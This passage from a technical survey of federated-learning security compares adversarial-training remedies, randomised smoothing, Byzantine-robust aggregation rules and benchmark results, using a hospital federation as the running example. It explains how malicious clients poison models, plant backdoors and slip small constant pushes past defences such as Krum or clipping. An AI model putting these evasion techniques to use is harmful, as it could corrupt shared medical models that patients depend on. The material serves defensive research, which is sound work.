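**SFAT**, from Zhu and colleagues, changes how the server averages the clients' models. Each client reports its error on its adversarial examples, and the server gives more weight to the clients with the smallest errors, whose examples have presumably skewed their models the least. In one of the tested settings, the fifth of clients with the smallest errors get 1.2 times their usual weight before the server rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With ten hospitals of equal size, two would each have a weight of 11.5% and the other eight would each have 9.6%.

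Zhu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to clients with large errors, and performance got worse, which supports their explanation. But the ranking multiplies each client's error by its share of the data, so a small hospital can get the extra weight just because it has little data. A malicious client could also report a false low error, although in this example it would gain only 1.5 percentage points of weight.

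**DBFAT**, from Zhang and colleagues, makes two changes to training on the client. The first gives more weight to images that are easy to attack. If PGD needs $d_i$ steps to fool the model on image $i$, the image's weight is

$$\rho_i=1-\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where the sum covers the batch. The second change penalises the client's model when its output on an adversarial image differs from the shared model's output on the clean original. The shared model has learned from everyone's data, so this counteracts the client's own bias.

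The published formula gives the images in a large batch nearly equal weights. If 100 images need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.998 and one that needs ten gets 0.98. Yet removing the weighting lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.8% to 25.9%, a larger drop than removing the penalty caused. The code may rescale the weights in a way the formula omits.

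### What the remedies gain under direct attack

In a direct attack, the attacker calculates the changes using the target model's own parameters. All three teams tested their methods against direct attacks on non-IID splits of CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, the standard for this dataset.

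| Study | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| | CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 58.1% | 32.6% | 29.2% |
| | SFAT | 63.4% | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 15.3% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| | DBFAT | 52.2% | 27.0% | 21.2% |

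CalFAT raised clean accuracy by almost 18 points but robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. It works well for restoring the accuracy lost to adversarial training on skewed data, but does little to make the model less vulnerable to attack. SFAT gained 2.5 points under AutoAttack. With 10 to 50 clients, its advantage under PGD was between 1.4 and 3 points.

DBFAT's gain of more than 12 points was over plain adversarial training, whose accuracy had almost collapsed in that comparison. Elsewhere in the same paper, plain adversarial training reached 46.8% clean accuracy on non-IID data. Under AutoAttack, DBFAT beat AVMixup, the best alternative in the same test, by 1.8 points.

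Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers divide data among clients so differently. On SVHN, plain adversarial training kept 66.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the division used by Zhu and colleagues, but only 13.6% with the more skewed division used by Chen and colleagues. The kind of skew also matters. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, where clients differed in their labels but not in the appearance of their images, FedRBN scored 21.3% under AutoAttack, slightly below plain adversarial training.

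*Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) notes that earlier studies all used convolutional networks, and examines vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It also describes a rule by Shah and colleagues that adjusts the number of local training passes to keep the clients' models from drifting apart.

### Much higher figures under transfer attacks

Xiong and colleagues report far better results in 2026, but they tested only transfer attacks between clients whose copies of the model differ somewhat. Besides plain adversarial training, they tested an added module that filters each image before the network sees it. The module uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength:

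$$x=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$$

The strengths lie on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The module multiplies them by adjustable factors and reassembles the image. Training sets those factors together with the network's parameters, so that it can weaken the patterns that attacks exploit. Each range covers the four attack methods from their undefended tests, with the same budget:

| Dataset and client data | Network | Plain adversarial training | With the added module |
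|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG11 | 78–84% | 80–85% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | WideResNet | 78–81% | 83–84% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | VGG11 | 45–49% | 50–54% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | WideResNet | 46–48% | 54–57% |
| SVHN, IID | VGG11 | 43–54% | 46–62% |
| SVHN, IID | WideResNet | 55–60% | 56–64% |
| SVHN, non-IID | VGG11 | 27–33% | 28–36% |
| SVHN, non-IID | WideResNet | 23–26% | 25–29% |

Without a defence, all of these figures were below 1%, so adversarial training helps against this attacker. Skewed data removed much of the benefit, lowering the figures by about 30 points or more in every pairing except VGG11 on SVHN, where the drop was smaller. The module's largest gain was about 9 points, for WideResNet on non-IID CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy also rose by 3 points. With VGG11 on the same data, clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6%.

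The percentages in this table don't apply when every client uses the final FedAvg model unchanged, because a malicious hospital can then attack that model directly. For CIFAR-10 with skewed data, the relevant figures in that case are the 21 to 32% that the three remedies kept under AutoAttack. The table's 45 to 57% is more useful where each client adapts its own copy and keeps it private, though an attacker who obtained a victim's copy could still attack it directly.

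### Sharing some of the data

If skewed data cause the problem, clients could share some examples to reduce the skew. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10 in two extreme cases, where each client had images from only one class or only two. They set aside a shared pool of 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, and gave every client some of it.

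With ten one-class clients and no sharing, clean accuracy was 11%, about as good as guessing among ten classes. When each client also received half the pool, clean accuracy rose to 67% and accuracy under PGD from 11% to 48%. A second experiment, with five two-class clients, varied the amount shared and measured robust accuracy under a one-step attack:

| Share of the pool given to each client | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
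|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 73.8% | 56.2% |

The first 1,000 shared images brought over 80% of the total gain in robust accuracy. This is encouraging because half the pool, which Dang and colleagues describe as a small amount, is large relative to a client's own data. In the ten-client experiment, each client had 4,000 images of its own and received 5,000 from the pool.

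The robust accuracies are probably too high. Dang and colleagues added random noise to the test images after the attack, which can disrupt the attacker's calculated changes, and they did not adapt the attack to account for it. Some results are also implausible. With ten clients and IID data, the model scored 77% under PGD but only 66% on clean images, perhaps because the two tests used different images. Their claim to outperform CalFAT has similar problems. Their robust accuracy is 50.2% in the text but 54.7% in the table, and the CalFAT figure of 35.0% matches the one its developers published without shared images. The jump after sharing is large enough that the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

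Sharing scans between hospitals poses a serious privacy risk. Patients' scans would leave the hospital that collected them, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and no later step could reliably retrieve them from a dishonest member. Differential privacy applied to the updates would not protect scans that other members can already open. Public scans, or scans from patients who have agreed to their release, would be a better source, though they may help less if they come from different scanners or patient groups.

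Sharing a common pool might also help an attacker, because it makes the clients' class proportions more similar. The theorem by Xiong and colleagues gives a tighter limit on the gap between two clients' errors when those proportions are similar, so adversarial examples may transfer more easily between the hospitals. This would offset some of the gain.

### A guarantee from random noise

Unlike adversarial training, which a stronger attack than PGD may defeat, randomised smoothing guarantees robustness to small changes. To classify a scan, the operator makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the scan shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the answers.

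Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact limit in 2019. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class has at most $p_B$, then no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula shortens to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and "tumour" has a probability of at least 99%, then

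$$R=0.25\times 2.326\approx 0.58$$

A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, is about 2.7/255 per value, a third of the usual budget of 8/255. Covering the full budget at the same 99% would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.75, which would hide most of the picture. On a greyscale scan of 512 by 512 pixels, the same change is only about 0.3/255 per pixel. The guarantee is more useful against changes confined to a few pixels. If an attacker alters only one pixel, it covers any change smaller than 58% of the brightness range.

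The operator can only estimate $p_A$ from the votes, so the calculation uses a cautious lower bound, and the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. CLEVER also uses random samples, but it has no comparable limit on the chance of error. Voting over a thousand noisy copies is slow because the classifier must run a thousand times for each scan.

Smoothing suits a federation well because the server's procedure doesn't change and clients only need to add noise to their training images so that the model learns to classify noisy scans. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* cites 2021 work by Chen, Kailkhura, Goldhahn and Zhou that combines smoothing with federated adversarial training. But the guarantee covers only whether an answer stays the same, so if a malicious hospital has taught the model to label a certain kind of tumour "clear", smoothing may certify that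 wrong answer as stable.

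## Aggregation rules that limit malicious clients

A single client can push a FedAvg model anywhere because averaging puts no limit on the size of an update. The server can prevent this by combining the updates with a different formula, usually without changing how clients train. Such formulas are the main defence against untargeted poisoning. They don't protect against evasion, and they would barely change FederatedTrust's robustness score, which doesn't take poisoning defences into account.

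The table shows the main rules applied to the earlier ten-client example, in which nine honest clients send updates between 0.8 and 1.2 (mean 1.0) and one malicious client sends −41. The number of clients is $n$, the number of malicious clients is $f$, and the number of model parameters is $d$.

| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | At most, out of ten | Server's work grows with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
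| Plain average | None | 0 | $nd$ | −3.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | 4 | $nd$ | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | As many as the server trims at each end | 1 (4 with more trimming) | $nd\log n$ | 0.975 |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | $2f+2<n$ | 3 | $n^2d$ | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | Less than half the total weight | 4, if weights are equal | $nd$ per step | 1.0 |
| Clipping at 1.2, then averaging | Fewer than half | 4 | $nd$ | 0.78 |
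| FLTrust | No fixed limit | – | $nd$, plus training on the server | 1.0 |

Every rule except the plain average gets the direction right, but this case is easy because the honest clients nearly agree and the attacker does not try to hide.

### Median and trimmed mean

For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes each parameter $j$ separately and uses the middle value:

$$\Delta[j]=\mathrm{median}\big(\Delta_1[j],\dots,\Delta_n[j]\big)$$

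While honest clients are the majority, the middle value can't lie outside the range of their updates, however extreme the others are.

For the trimmed mean, the server drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter, a share $\beta$ at each end, and averages the rest:

$$\Delta[j]=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{i\in U_j}\Delta_i[j]$$

where $U_j$ is the set of clients that remain. With $\beta=0.1$, the server in the example drops −41 and also an honest 1.2, which is why the result is slightly below 1.0. The operator has to guess the share of malicious clients and set $\beta$ at least that high. If one of the clients that sent 1.0 had sent −41 as well, one of the two bad values would have survived the trimming and pulled the result down to about −4.3.

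*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested the median and the trimmed mean with 40 clients, two of which trained on digits with reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). A simple classifier's accuracy on MNIST fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

They also worked out how the error in the learned parameters depends on the amount of data. If each client holds $N$ examples and a share $s$ of clients is malicious, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is

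$$\frac{s}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}\quad\text{(trimmed mean)},\qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}+\frac{1}{N}\quad\text{(median)}$$

The extra term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. For ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each, the extra term is 0.001, much smaller than the second term of 0.01. For 1,000 phones with ten examples each, the second term is still 0.01, but the extra term is 0.1. The median therefore suits a few clients with plenty of data better than many clients with little. The analysis assumes IID data.

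Both rules are weaker in large models because they treat every parameter separately. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes them as simple, fast and still good with few parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), their worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the best known rules avoid this growth. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 in theory, though real attacks may cause far less error.

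### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. The server gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ closest other updates, and adopts the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. With ten clients and $f=1$, each score adds up seven distances. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.12, and −41 scores more than 12,000.

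If the rule counted each update's distances to all the others, two malicious clients could cooperate to defeat it. One would send an extreme update that pulls the centre of the whole group far from the honest clients, and the other would send exactly that centre and be selected. Counting only the nearest neighbours makes the extreme update irrelevant.

With one malicious client in ten, Krum's guarantee holds only if the true gradient is at least 4.8 times as long as the typical error in a single client's gradient. This may be true early in training, but the gradient shrinks as the model improves and the errors don't shrink with it. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that near the end of training an attacker can use this noise to bias Krum's choice. Larger batches help, since quadrupling the batch size halves the error. Krum also compares every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons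 rises from 45 with ten clients to 499,500 with 1,000.

Krum also wastes most of the training, because the server uses one client's update and throws away the rest. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, averaging the best nine gives 1.0 from all the honest clients instead of from one. Practitioners have long preferred it, but the first proof for the usual version, which scores the updates only once, came from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by its worst possible squared error, divided by the variance of the honest updates:

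$$\kappa^*=\sup\frac{\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2}$$

Here $F$ is the rule, $S$ is any set of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar\Delta_S$ is their mean. No rule can get below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 for one malicious client in ten. For the same case, the formulas give a range of 0.8 to 6.6 for Krum and 0.5 to 2.6 for Multi-Krum with nine updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an earlier upper bound of 6.75 for Krum. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better here, but they show that neither rule is close to the theoretical limit.

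### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{k}\alpha_k\lVert z-\Delta_k\rVert$$

where $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s weight. Because the distances aren't squared, a remote update pulls no harder than a nearby one. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute it by repeated averaging. The server starts from some point, divides each client's weight by the distance of its update from that point, takes the new weighted average and repeats. In the ten-client example, starting from the plain average of −3.2, the first step gives 0.49, the second 0.92 and the third 0.93. The exact answer is 1.0. Three steps are a common choice, which *FedSECA* (2024) also used in its tests.

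Because each step is only a weighted average, the method also works under secure aggregation, where the server never sees individual updates, but this takes about three times the communication. Under secure aggregation, the guarantee assumes that malicious clients send false updates but otherwise follow the averaging procedure. The guarantee also weakens as malicious clients gain weight. If they hold 10% of the weight, the result can lie up to 2.25 times as far from any chosen point as the furthest honest update, and if they hold 40%, up to six times as far.

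When the geometric median weights clients by the amount of data they report, a hospital with 60% of the scans has more than half the weight, so the median is that hospital's update. Equal weights prevent this and remove any reason to lie about the amount of data, but they give a clinic with 1,000 scans as much weight as a hospital with 6,000.

### Clipping, and small pushes over many rounds

Norm clipping, also called norm bounding, shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$ and then averages as usual:

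$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_k\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}$$

With a limit of 1.2, the −41 becomes −1.2 and the average is (9.0 − 1.2)/10 = 0.78. The attacker loses most of its influence but still lowers the average to 0.22 below the honest result in every round.

Every rule in the table is vulnerable to a small, constant push, which can do a great deal of harm over many rounds. Suppose the combined update to one parameter varies randomly from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker shifts it by 0.1. Nobody would notice this in a single round. But random variations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while the attacker's shift always has the same sign and adds up in full. After 100 rounds, both totals are about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the random part is about 100 and the attacker's is 1,000. In practice,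 the honest clients' updates counteract the shift once the error begins to hurt their accuracy, so the model tends to settle at a worse point instead of drifting indefinitely.

The error that malicious clients can introduce also matters more as training goes on. Most rules guarantee that the result lies within some distance of the mean of the honest clients' updates, but they don't guarantee its direction. Late in training that mean is close to zero, so an error that was harmless at the start can reverse the step.

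Centred clipping tries to stop this by using the past. The server measures each update from the previous round's result $v$ and limits only the difference, to a radius $\tau$:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

If the previous result was 1.0 and the radius is 0.2, the malicious client contributes −0.2 and the new result is 0.98, much better than 0.78. The radius can be small because it only has to cover how far honest updates differ from the previous result, not their full length.

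Momentum lets the server tighten the clipping further. Each client sends a running average $x_i$, such as nine tenths of its previous message plus one tenth of its new gradient. If the noise is independent from round to round, this averaging cuts its standard deviation to about 23% of the original, while an attacker's constant push keeps its full size and becomes easier to limit. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced this combination of momentum and centred clipping, and reports that it consistently beat the alternatives in its tests. Centred clipping also kept good accuracy at radii from 0.1 to 1,000, even without momentum.

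Momentum has two limits in federated learning. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier updates to average. Momentum also removes only random noise, so updates from two hospitals with different patients will still differ after a thousand rounds.

### FLTrust

FLTrust gives the server an opinion of its own. The operator collects a small clean dataset, called root data, and the server trains on it in every round to produce a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each client gets a trust score that depends on the angle $\theta_i$ between its update and the reference. The server then rescales all the updates to the reference's length and averages them by trust:

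$$S_i=\max(0,\cos\theta_i),\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

If the server's own update in the example is 1.0, the update of −41 points the opposite way and scores zero. All nine honest updates score 1 and become 1.0 after rescaling. In a real model with many parameters, the angles vary. An update at 60 degrees to the server's update scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores zero.

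FLTrust is the only rule in the table that doesn't need an honest majority. It relies instead on the root data. If they contain poisoned examples, or no patients like those of an honest cancer centre, the reference update will point the wrong way for that centre. A careful attacker can also send updates at a moderate angle to the reference, which keeps some trust while pushing the model away from the reference direction.

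### Bucketing and mixing for non-IID data

Skewed data distorts the results of these rules much more than an obvious −41 does. In the earlier skewed example, the honest updates are −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, again with a mean of 1.0, and the attacker copies the honest −2. The plain average is 0.7. Trimming one value from each end gives 0.625, which is worse than no defence. Krum does even worse. It picks the update with the lowest score, and an update of 0 scores 16 while an update of 1 scores 19, so the server adopts 0 and this parameter does not change. Only the median returns 1.0, partly because three honest clients happened to send that value.

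There are two common remedies, and both make the updates more alike before the main rule sees them.

**Bucketing** shuffles the updates, splits them into small groups and averages each group. The server then applies Krum, or another rule, to the group averages. With groups of two, the variance between honest groups' averages is about half the variance between honest clients' updates. But one malicious client corrupts its group's average, so one malicious client in ten becomes one corrupted average in five. For Krum, the condition becomes $2f+2<n/B$, where $B$ is the group size. Ten hospitals in pairs satisfy it with one malicious hospital (4 < 5) but not with two (6 > 5).

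**Nearest-neighbour mixing**, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the skewed example, each client's value becomes the average of nine values, leaving out the furthest. The ten values then range from 0.33 to 1.0 instead of from −2 to 4, so Krum can no longer choose 0 and its worst choice is 0.33. Unlike bucketing, mixing doesn't raise the share of malicious inputs through random grouping, but the server has to compare every pair of clients.

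### The FLPoison benchmark

Researchers usually test a new rule against a few attacks they choose themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark, FLPoison, to compare the rules under the same conditions. It covers 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training procedures (FedSGD and FedOpt) and two kinds of client data (IID, and non-IID with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5), for a total of 2,040 combinations. FedSGD combines the clients' updates after every local step. In FedOpt, clients make five local passes per round, and with the benchmark's settings the procedure amounts to FedAvg with equal weights.

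Eight of the attacks manipulate updates directly to lower accuracy. Some send random noise or reversed updates, while MinMax and MinSum alter the updates as much as they can while keeping them about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to each other. The other seven attacks use false data, mostly to plant backdoors.

Several defences in the benchmark are new here:

- Bulyan selects updates with Krum, then averages the values of each parameter that are closest to the median.
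- DnC looks for the main direction in which the updates differ and drops the clients that lie furthest along it.
- SignGuard groups updates by their lengths and their mix of positive and negative signs, and keeps the largest group.
- Auror groups clients by their most telling parameters and keeps the majority.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.
- DeepSight, FLAME and CRFL target backdoors.

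The table shows averages over both training procedures and both kinds of client data. Higher accuracy and lower attack success rates are better. Without an attack, average accuracy across the defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of data attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
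| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
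| Bucketing (with Krum) | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| Auror | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | failed to run | 47.9% | failed to run |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| CRFL | 68.9% | 51.4% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% | failed to run |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

On MNIST, six of the defences did worse than plain averaging under model poisoning: Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, Bulyan, the geometric median and bucketing. This may be because, as the skewed example suggests, averaging limits a malicious update hidden among honest ones to its share of the weight, while a rule that selects a few updates may select the malicious one.

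The large share of malicious clients also explains some of the poor results. The FedOpt tests had 4 malicious clients out of 20, and the FedSGD tests apparently had 24 out of 50. With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, Krum needs $2f+2<n$, so it would have been just outside its guarantee in the FedSGD tests, where 2 × 24 + 2 = 50. Bulyan needs $4f+3\le n$, which would have required 99 clients. Bucketing did not meet its condition even in the FedOpt tests, because it needed more than 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 groups and pairing 20 clients makes only 10. Its bad scores are a reason not to use it with many attackers, but they are little evidence of how it performs within its limits.

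FLTrust came first on both datasets, and its accuracy on non-IID MNIST stayed close to 90% while most rules fell below 60%. But it had a considerable advantage because the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. A hospital federation that relies on public scans from other countries shouldn't expect the same result.

The FedOpt results are the most relevant to a federation of organisations, because they combine ordinary FedAvg-style training with the 20% share that two hospitals in ten would represent. Accuracy under model poisoning was as follows:

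| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.5% | 47.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| SignGuard | 95.5% | 74.2% | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

DnC beat FLTrust in three of the four columns without any clean data. On skewed MNIST, however, it was 16 points behind.

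Attacks designed to avoid detection did more damage when the data was non-IID. Under FedOpt on MNIST, average accuracy across the defences under the MinSum attack was 91.0% with IID data but only 24.5% with non-IID data. Random noise, which is not designed to avoid detection, did less damage with non-IID data than with IID data. On CIFAR-10, though, random noise was the most harmful attack overall, with an average accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 65.7% for MinSum, so it would be a mistake to design a defence only against subtle attacks.

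An aggregation rule that works well against untargeted poisoning may do little against backdoors. On MNIST, norm clipping kept accuracy 15 points higher than plain averaging did, but data attacks succeeded almost as often as with no defence. With the median, 54.5% of data attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. Krum and Multi-Krum had mediocre accuracy under model poisoning, but data attacks against them succeeded only about 9% of the time on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend them where false data is the concern.

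In a separate MNIST test, the researchers raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%. Accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. They also found that most of the statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long to run as plain averaging, while DnC took 735 times as long and DeepSight 1.7 million times as long. Averaging is so quick that even DnC should be practical for ten hospitals, but DeepSight's running time could be an obstacle.

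In *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), the malicious clients don't communicate with each other and know nothing about the server's rule, but their attack still got past eight existing defences in tests on six datasets. Clean data on the server helped, but Mouri and colleagues object that holding client data there violates a basic principle of federated learning. Their objection doesn't apply to public scans, or to scans from patients who agreed to this use.

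### Honest clients that look malicious

All of these rules limit the influence of unusual updates, including those from honest clients. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, nine report 0 as the best value of a parameter and an honest cancer centre reports 9. The median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the centre reported 900, so the centre has no influence on this parameter even though it does its share of the training in every round. Multi-Krum can have the same effect. If the server averages the best nine of ten updates, it drops one client per round even when nobody is malicious, and if the differences between hospitals are stable, it will often drop the same one.

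The patients bear the cost, and average accuracy may hide it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, use two measures that would reveal it. One compares how often two groups receive a positive prediction. The other, which is more useful for diagnosis, compares how often the model detects the condition in people who have it:

$$\big|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=0,\,y=1)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=1,\,y=1)\big|$$

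where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ the truth and $a$ the group. If the classifier finds 90% of tumours in general patients but 70% in the cancer centre's patients, the gap is 0.20. Attackers can also widen such gaps on purpose, for example by swapping the recorded sex of patients in their training data.

One reply is to correct unusual updates instead of dropping them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a rule called BR-DRAG, which uses root data as FLTrust does. The server rescales each update to the reference's length and then turns it towards the reference:

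$$\Delta_i'=(1-\lambda_i)\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\Delta_i+\lambda_i\Delta_0,\qquad \lambda_i=c\,(1-\cos\theta_i)$$

Suppose the cancer centre's update is at 90 degrees to the reference and $c=0.5$. FLTrust would ignore the update, but BR-DRAG sets $\lambda_i=0.5$ and keeps half of the centre's own direction. An update pointing the opposite way gets $\lambda_i=1$ and becomes a copy of the reference. In experiments on three image datasets, BR-DRAG performed better than FLTrust and the geometric median under severe skew and many attackers. Its obvious drawback is that a malicious update at 90 degrees also keeps half of its direction.

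Another approach is to use clients that the operator already knows are honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that a filter which always splits clients into two groups will reject honest ones in rounds without an attack. Their server needs at least two known honest clients, which it uses to identify the honest group and recover scattered members that a first pass rejected. They report better accuracy than earlier defences at both low and high shares of malicious clients. A federation of hospitals could plausibly audit two members, but a phone service would find it hard to verify that any particular phone is honest.

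GuardFed scores every client on accuracy and fairness between groups, using a small amount of clean data on the server, extended with synthetic examples. In its tests, it preserved accuracy and fairness better than existing defences. It still excludes clients that score below a threshold, so a hospital with rare patients could be excluded if the clean data doesn't include similar people.

These replies all depend on extra information, either clean data or clients known to be honest. Without it, the server can't tell an honest cancer centre from an attacker who sends the same update. Clipping is probably the mildest choice for a federation without this information, because it limits a client's influence without removing it.

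### Choosing a rule

The size of the federation should usually decide first, because it determines how large a share an attacker can control.

| Federation | Client data | Clean server data | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many phones | Any | Not needed | Norm clipping, with a cap on examples per client |
| Many phones, weak checks on fake clients | Any | Yes | FLTrust |
| Ten or more organisations | Similar | No | DnC or the median |
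| Ten or more organisations | Skewed | No | DnC, or nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the median or Multi-Krum |
| Ten or more organisations | Any | Yes | FLTrust, or BR-DRAG if honest members differ greatly |
| Three or four organisations | Any | No | The median |

For a large phone service, the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues support norm clipping. Comparing thousands of updates in pairs would add computation to address a problem the service probably doesn't have. This no longer holds if an attacker can register fake phones cheaply, because the share of malicious clients could then approach or exceed half, and only a rule that uses outside information has a chance of working at that level.

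The recommendation of DnC for organisations rests mainly on FLPoison's FedOpt results, which used 20 clients and two image datasets. The evidence for mixing is mostly theoretical, and FLPoison didn't include it. An operator with skewed data should therefore compare DnC and mixing on a split that resembles the real federation, and check each member's accuracy separately, because a good average can hide the fact that a rule excludes the cancer centre.

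Very small federations have few options. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one malicious member, so three hospitals can't use it. The median of three updates stays within the range of the two honest ones, whatever the third hospital sends. But that range is wide if the two honest hospitals have very different patients, and an attacker can choose where in it the model ends up. Careful control over who can access each hospital's training machine will probably protect such a federation more than any aggregation rule.

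## Defences against backdoors

A backdoor such as the white square barely changes accuracy on ordinary scans, and the other hospitals have no scans with the square on which to test the model. The backdoor is also hard to detect by inspecting the updates, because honest updates already differ widely and an attacker can add a penalty to its training that keeps its update close to what is expected.

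Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that little of an attack's damage may appear in overall accuracy. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and added fake clients that labelled 1s as 7s. With two fakes, the model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s, but accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two were enough because only one honest client had any 1s. Checking accuracy on each digit separately would have exposed this attack, since the model no longer got any 1s right. A backdoor with a trigger would pass that check, because the model would still classify ordinary 1s correctly.

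### Model replacement

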